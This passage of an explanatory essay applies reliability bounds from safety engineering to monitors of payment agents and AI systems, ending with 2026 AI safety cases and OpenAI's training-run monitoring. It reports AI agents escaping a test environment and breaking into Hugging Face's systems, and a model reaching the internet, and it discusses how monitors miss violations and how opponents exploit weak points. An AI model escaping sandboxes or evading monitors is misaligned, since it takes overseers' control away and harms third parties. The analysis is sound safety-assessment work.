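In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, p is 10⁻³ and q is 10⁻². The product of p and q is also 10⁻⁵, so the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the engineers improve both components until p and q are each 10⁻⁴, the product becomes 1,000 times smaller, but the total falls by only about half, to just over 10⁻⁵. The total cannot fall below C, however good the two components are.

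The value of C comes partly from a British practice called a claim limit, a cap on the reliability that assessors will accept for a system however good the evidence is. The cap is usually around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and the recommended limit for common causes in civil nuclear systems is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be a plausible estimate for common faults alone, but they use 10⁻⁵ to also cover any remaining connection between the assessor's beliefs about A and B. They leave open whether this shows that people should distrust claims of extreme reliability or that their own method is too crude for such claims.

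A payment agent and its monitor may share a list of approved accounts. If a fraudster gets his account onto the list, the agent may pay him, and the monitor will allow the payment even if the monitor's code is perfect. For a system with a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the rate of failures from shared parts to f × q. They expect good design to keep this rate low, since a monitor can be much simpler than the system it watches and can check a different property.

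The monitor also adds a risk of false alarms. The limit on these has the same form, except that Littlewood and Rushby do not assume the worst of an imperfect monitor. They multiply its probability of imperfection by the rate at which it would raise false alarms if it were imperfect, which testers can estimate. If both figures are around 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁶. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm a false alarm does. On Flight 903, the pilots lost their displays. For a payment monitor, an undetected payment might cost $50,000 and a false alarm $200. With 0.1 undetected payments and five false alarms a year, the expected cost is $6,000, compared with $500,000 without a monitor.

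Aircraft guidelines already allow a similar trade. A system can reach the highest level of assurance, A, if its main component meets only level C but its monitor meets level A.

### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a way to avoid assumptions about how the assessor's beliefs are connected. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that q is below 10⁻⁴. If both claims are true, p × q is below 10⁻⁸. The chance that at least one is false is at most 5% plus 10%, even if the same mistake would make both false. She can therefore be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

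The result is weaker than it looks because the assessor has claimed nothing about the remaining 15% of cases. If the system always failed in that 15%, its overall failure probability would be 15%, not 10⁻⁸. Doubts also add up across claims, so an argument that depends on ten claims, each with 95% confidence, guarantees only 50% confidence in its conclusion.

### Learning about perfection from a clean record

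Tests can lower the probability that a monitor is imperfect, as well as the bound on its miss rate. How far they lower that probability depends on how often the assessor thinks imperfect monitors miss. A long clean record is good evidence that the monitor is perfect if imperfect ones usually miss a lot, but weak evidence if they miss so rarely that they would have produced the same record.

The table shows the effect of 10,000 clean demands on an assessor who began with an even chance of perfection.

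| What she believes about the miss rate of an imperfect monitor | Probability of imperfection after the tests |
|---|---|
| It is 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| Every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely | about 1 in 10,000 |
| It is 1 in 10,000 | 27% |
| It is 1 in a million | almost 50% |

The assessor in the second row can be 99.99% confident that the monitor will never miss anything. A perfect monitor never fails, so the probability of perfection is a lower limit on the chance of surviving any number of further demands. In the earlier calculation, which included no initial belief in perfection, the same 10,000 clean demands gave the monitor only an even chance of surviving another 10,000. Both calculations use the same test results and the same assumption about imperfect monitors, so the whole difference comes from starting with an even chance of perfection.

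Littlewood and Rushby cite a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo that the longer software runs without failure, the more assessors should attribute this to perfection rather than to a very low failure rate. They see support for this in the good record of software that met the highest aviation standards. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) describes a less encouraging case, in which an assessor can state only her initial probability of perfection and one further fact about the likely miss rates of imperfect software. Many sets of beliefs fit these two statements. Under the most pessimistic set, even an infinite number of clean tests does not raise her confidence in perfection, because the software may be imperfect but fail extremely rarely.

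The pessimistic case has some empirical support. Littlewood and Strigini's data on large systems included many faults that each caused an error only once in thousands of years. If a third of imperfect monitors had only faults of that kind, an assessor who initially gave a monitor a 50% chance of being perfect could never become more than 75% confident through testing.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some very small number ε. They give the example of a reactor that makes two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years. If ε is about 10⁻⁴, there is a 99% chance of no failure in all 100 demands, so the owner would probably never notice that the system was not perfect. The product bound becomes

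ε × (1 − q) + p × q,

where q is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect.

Tests can lower this q under any prior that gives quasi-perfection some chance. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or more would survive 100,000 demands with a probability of at most about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record of that length nearly rules it out. However, the bound then includes an extra term, ε. With p = 10⁻³, q = 10⁻² and ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the product of p and q alone. An assessor who wants a bound close to that product has to choose a much smaller ε, which takes many more tests to support.

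### When a pessimistic assumption becomes optimistic

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, doubts that any assessor could defend as plausible what the product bound implies about component B. The bound is safe because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A fails once in 1,000 demands, B must then either never fail or fail at least once in 1,000 demands, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 would be impossible.

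The assumption leads to a false conclusion when the assessor uses it to learn from experience. Suppose A fails on some demand and B succeeds. Under the assumption, an imperfect B would have failed too, so the assessor has to conclude with certainty that B is perfect. A company would likewise have to conclude that its monitor was perfect the first time it blocked a forbidden payment. This is wrong because a monitor with a 32-bit fault would also block most forbidden payments.

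Popov shows that the assumption remains pessimistic if neither component fails in the tests. Once either component fails on its own, the predictions may become too optimistic. Even after tests with no failures, an assessor who initially treated A's failure rate and B's perfection as unrelated may no longer be justified in doing so.

He also warns against recording only whether the whole system failed. If B fails but A succeeds, the reactor still shuts down and the event goes in the log as another success, even though B has proved imperfect. A company with two payment monitors should likewise record each one's verdict separately.

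The inequality still holds despite these criticisms. An assessor can use the assumption to calculate a bound from a value of q that she has justified in some other way, but she should not use the assumption to update q.

### Proving most cases and testing the rest

A developer may be able to prove her monitor correct for most inputs but not all. Such a proof can greatly reduce the number of tests she needs, though it doesn't show that the monitor is perfect. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a small safety monitor that receives a whole number x, where small values are much more common than large ones. A solver can prove that the monitor always gives the right answer when x is below 50, but when x is 50 or more, the answer depends on a condition too complicated for the solver.

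Only about one input in 175 has a value of 50 or more, so a tester who samples from all inputs wastes nearly all her tests on cases the solver has already proved. If she samples only from values of 50 and above, each test is about 175 times as informative.

In general, let w be the share of real inputs that the proof doesn't cover. If n tests in that region find no failure, the failure rate there is at most 3/n by the rule of three, and the overall rate is at most 3w/n. To show that the overall rate is below τ, the tester needs

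n = 3w/τ

clean tests, compared with 3/τ without the proof. For a target of one failure in a billion, she would need three billion tests without a proof. If the proof covers 99.9% of inputs she needs three million, and if it covers all but one in a million she needs 3,000. If w is already below τ, she needs none.

Suppose the payment monitor has a complete proof for payments in dollars but relies on an outside service to convert foreign currencies. If one in 1,000 forbidden payments is in a foreign currency, the developer can support an overall miss rate of one in a million with 3,000 clean tests of forbidden foreign-currency payments.

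Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, chooses at each step whether to attempt a proof or run more tests. Its guarantee, like that of Li and colleagues' method, holds whenever the user stops. One experiment tested whether a program's rate of heavy loads was above or below a given limit. DiSE needed about 520 runs even when the rate was very close to the limit, while plain sampling could not decide the closest cases in 200,000 runs.

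They also compared three methods on 126 programs from a software verification competition.

| Method | Programs with an exact answer | Median margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Proof only | 51 | 0.043 |
| DiSE | 59 | 0.0030 |

Sampling had the smallest median error, partly because many of the rates were close to zero, but it could not give an exact answer. The programs had no record of real use, so Ray and Thakkar had to assume a distribution that favoured small numbers. The results show how well the tool works under that assumption, and the programs' real failure rates could be quite different.

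To use their formula, the tester must also know w, the share of forbidden payments that are foreign. If that share really is one in 100, the 3,000 tests support a miss rate as low as one in 100,000. But an opponent who learns that foreign payments are the weak point can make all his attempts in foreign currencies, which raises w to 1. The lowest miss rate the same tests support is then one in 1,000.

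### What the bound gives an AI monitor

For a learned classifier, q is close to 1, so the product bound is hardly lower than f, the rate of violations without a monitor. Often q is exactly 1 because somebody has already found a miss, as Kezins and colleagues did in all three of their classifiers. A proof about part of the network does not help unless it rules out every miss.

Quasi-perfection is no easier to show. Suppose the text monitor receives 1,000 harmful prompts a day for ten years, and its developer wants a 99% chance that it misses none of them. The miss rate would have to be below 2.8 in a billion. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 1.1 billion tests without a miss to show this.

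A small rule-checker can do much better. If the payment monitor has 200 lines of code, a machine-checked proof and a long clean record, an assessor might reasonably put its probability of imperfection at 1%. The company can also keep a learned classifier in front of it and treat the agent and classifier together as the unreliable component. Suppose the agent attempts ten forbidden payments a year and the classifier catches 90% of them. One a year then reaches the rule-checker, so the bound on undetected forbidden payments is 0.01 a year. The bound doesn't require the classifier's misses to be independent of the rule-checker's.

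When the figure is this small, faults shared by both monitors soon account for most of it. If a fraudster gets onto the approved list and receives a payment about once in 50 years, that adds 0.02 a year, twice as much as everything else combined. The company would gain more by having a second person check the list than by improving either monitor.

The 1% also refers only to the written rule, which still allows a $900 payment to a fraudster. A developer can therefore get a low probability of imperfection by choosing a rule that is easy to satisfy.

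### Safety cases in 2026

A safety case is supposed to bring such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them, but the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems is new.

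On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

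Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, monitors should watch the training run live with high recall, meaning a low miss rate, and an urgent alert should call a person and pause the run automatically. Developers should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. This removes one shared cause of failure, since an agent that escaped could otherwise delete the evidence investigators need. These recommendations are not evidence that any particular monitor has a low miss rate.

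OpenAI had already described its own system in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent might therefore continue for an hour after the concern arises. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

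Adding stages of this kind does not by itself make misses rarer, because the investigators examine only what the classifiers pass on. A violation escapes if either stage overlooks it. If the classifiers miss 5% of violations and the investigators wrongly dismiss 5% of the rest, the system misses 9.75%. The later stages are useful because they reduce false alarms, which lets the developer lower the classifiers' thresholds and catch more violations at the start.

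Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two incidents that OpenAI offers as evidence that the system works. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors, they raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

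Each incident is one demand on the monitors, and they missed neither. Even if both were random samples of future incidents, this would support an upper bound of only 78% on the miss rate. The replay is weaker evidence than a random sample, because OpenAI expanded the monitors in response to the same incident. The September case is better evidence, since nobody knew about it beforehand, but an escape that the monitors missed might never have been recorded. Both results show that the alarm can come early enough to be useful when an attack takes many hours, though it would help little against an agent that needed only five minutes.

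OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says safety cases have become part of the company's process. It describes several layers of protection, so that OpenAI depends less on any one. Besides monitoring its models, the company trains them in sandboxes without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The isolation is a structural guarantee if the installed system matches the design. The attempts to break out support a type (d) claim, about opponents with those models' abilities.

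The sandbox is the layer that could most plausibly be perfect. If it had a 1% probability of being imperfect, the product bound on the rate of undetected escapes would be a hundredth of the rate at which models make escape attempts that the monitors miss. But models got out in both July and September, and after each repair OpenAI has to argue again that the new configuration is perfect. If an assessor gave the latest configuration a 50% chance of having another hole, the bound would be half the rate of missed attempts. She would also have to allow for a model attempting more escapes once it has found a hole.
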